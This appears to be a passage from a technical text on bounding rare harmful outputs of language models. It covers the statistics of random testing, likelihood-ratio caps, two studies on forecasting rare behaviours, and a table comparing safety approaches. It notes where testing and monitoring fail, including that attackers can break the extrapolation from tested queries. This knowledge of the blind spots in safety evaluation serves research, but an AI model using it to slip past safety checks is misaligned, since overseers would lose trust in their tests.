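If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n random prompts reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. A clean test therefore supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the failure rate is below 3/n. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million prompts. The 30 clean results in the consensus-sampling experiment are compatible with an unsafe rate of 10%. (Kalai and colleagues report an upper limit of 12%, from a slightly stricter interval.)

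The limit applies to the mix of prompts in the test. If a class of requests makes up one in 10,000 prompts, 3 million random prompts include about 300 from that class, enough to support a failure rate below 1% within it. Testing 300 such requests directly would support the same conclusion with a ten-thousandth as many prompts, but only if someone has thought of the class. No number of random tests can establish a maximum failure rate that holds for every input, because a prompt outside the sample may fail every time.

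The same reasoning applies to a cap on the likelihood ratio. Suppose a developer samples 3,000 responses from the new policy and none has a ratio above M. With 95% confidence, responses above the cap then make up less than 0.1% of its output, and

new(E) ≤ M × reference(E) + 0.001

for any event E over the same mix of prompts. The last term swamps the first for anything very rare. It is the δ from the KL version of near access-freeness, and it also limits the sequence-level checks described earlier. Best-of-n and consensus sampling avoid the problem because their caps follow from how the system selects its answers, and need no testing.

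*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways to estimate probabilities that are too small for ordinary sampling. It tests them on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, samples them more often than they naturally occur, and corrects for this with likelihood ratios. For instance, if a one-in-a-million input makes up a tenth of the sample, each occurrence counts for 1/100,000. The other method fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the rare output. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But it can badly underestimate the probability if the search misses an important kind of input.

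Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), worked with larger models. For each query, they estimated the probability of a harmful response, even when it was tiny. The largest probability in a set of queries grew predictably with the size of the set, so they could extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They predicted the emergence of several harmful behaviors, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The extrapolation assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones. Attackers can break that assumption, and so can ordinary users who word their requests differently.

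The table compares what each approach offers a developer.

| Approach | What it bounds | Over which inputs | Main cost | Can a developer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Probability of any action, relative to the reference | Each single decision | Limits rare good actions, and weakens over repeated decisions | The cap holds by construction, but the reference may be unsafe |
| Near access-freeness | Probability of copying a work, relative to a model that never saw it | Each single prompt | Extra models trained on separate data | Yes, if each work is in only one part of the data |
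| Consensus sampling | Probability of any output, relative to the safest s models | Each single prompt | Several models and unanswered prompts | The cap holds by construction, but not the safety of s models |
| Chance-constrained fine-tuning | Share of examples on which a desired response became less likely | The chosen safety examples | Less learning and about twice the time per step | Yes, on those examples only |
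| Pessimistic imitator | KL from a trusted person | All situations, with high probability | Requests for human help | No, because nobody can build it yet |
| Robust policy optimization | Lowest average reward within a KL limit, in theory | The training prompts, on average | A setting that depends on the size of later changes | Only by trying later updates |
| Random testing | Failure rate, at about 3/n | The tested mix of prompts | Many samples for low rates | Yes, but not for the worst input |
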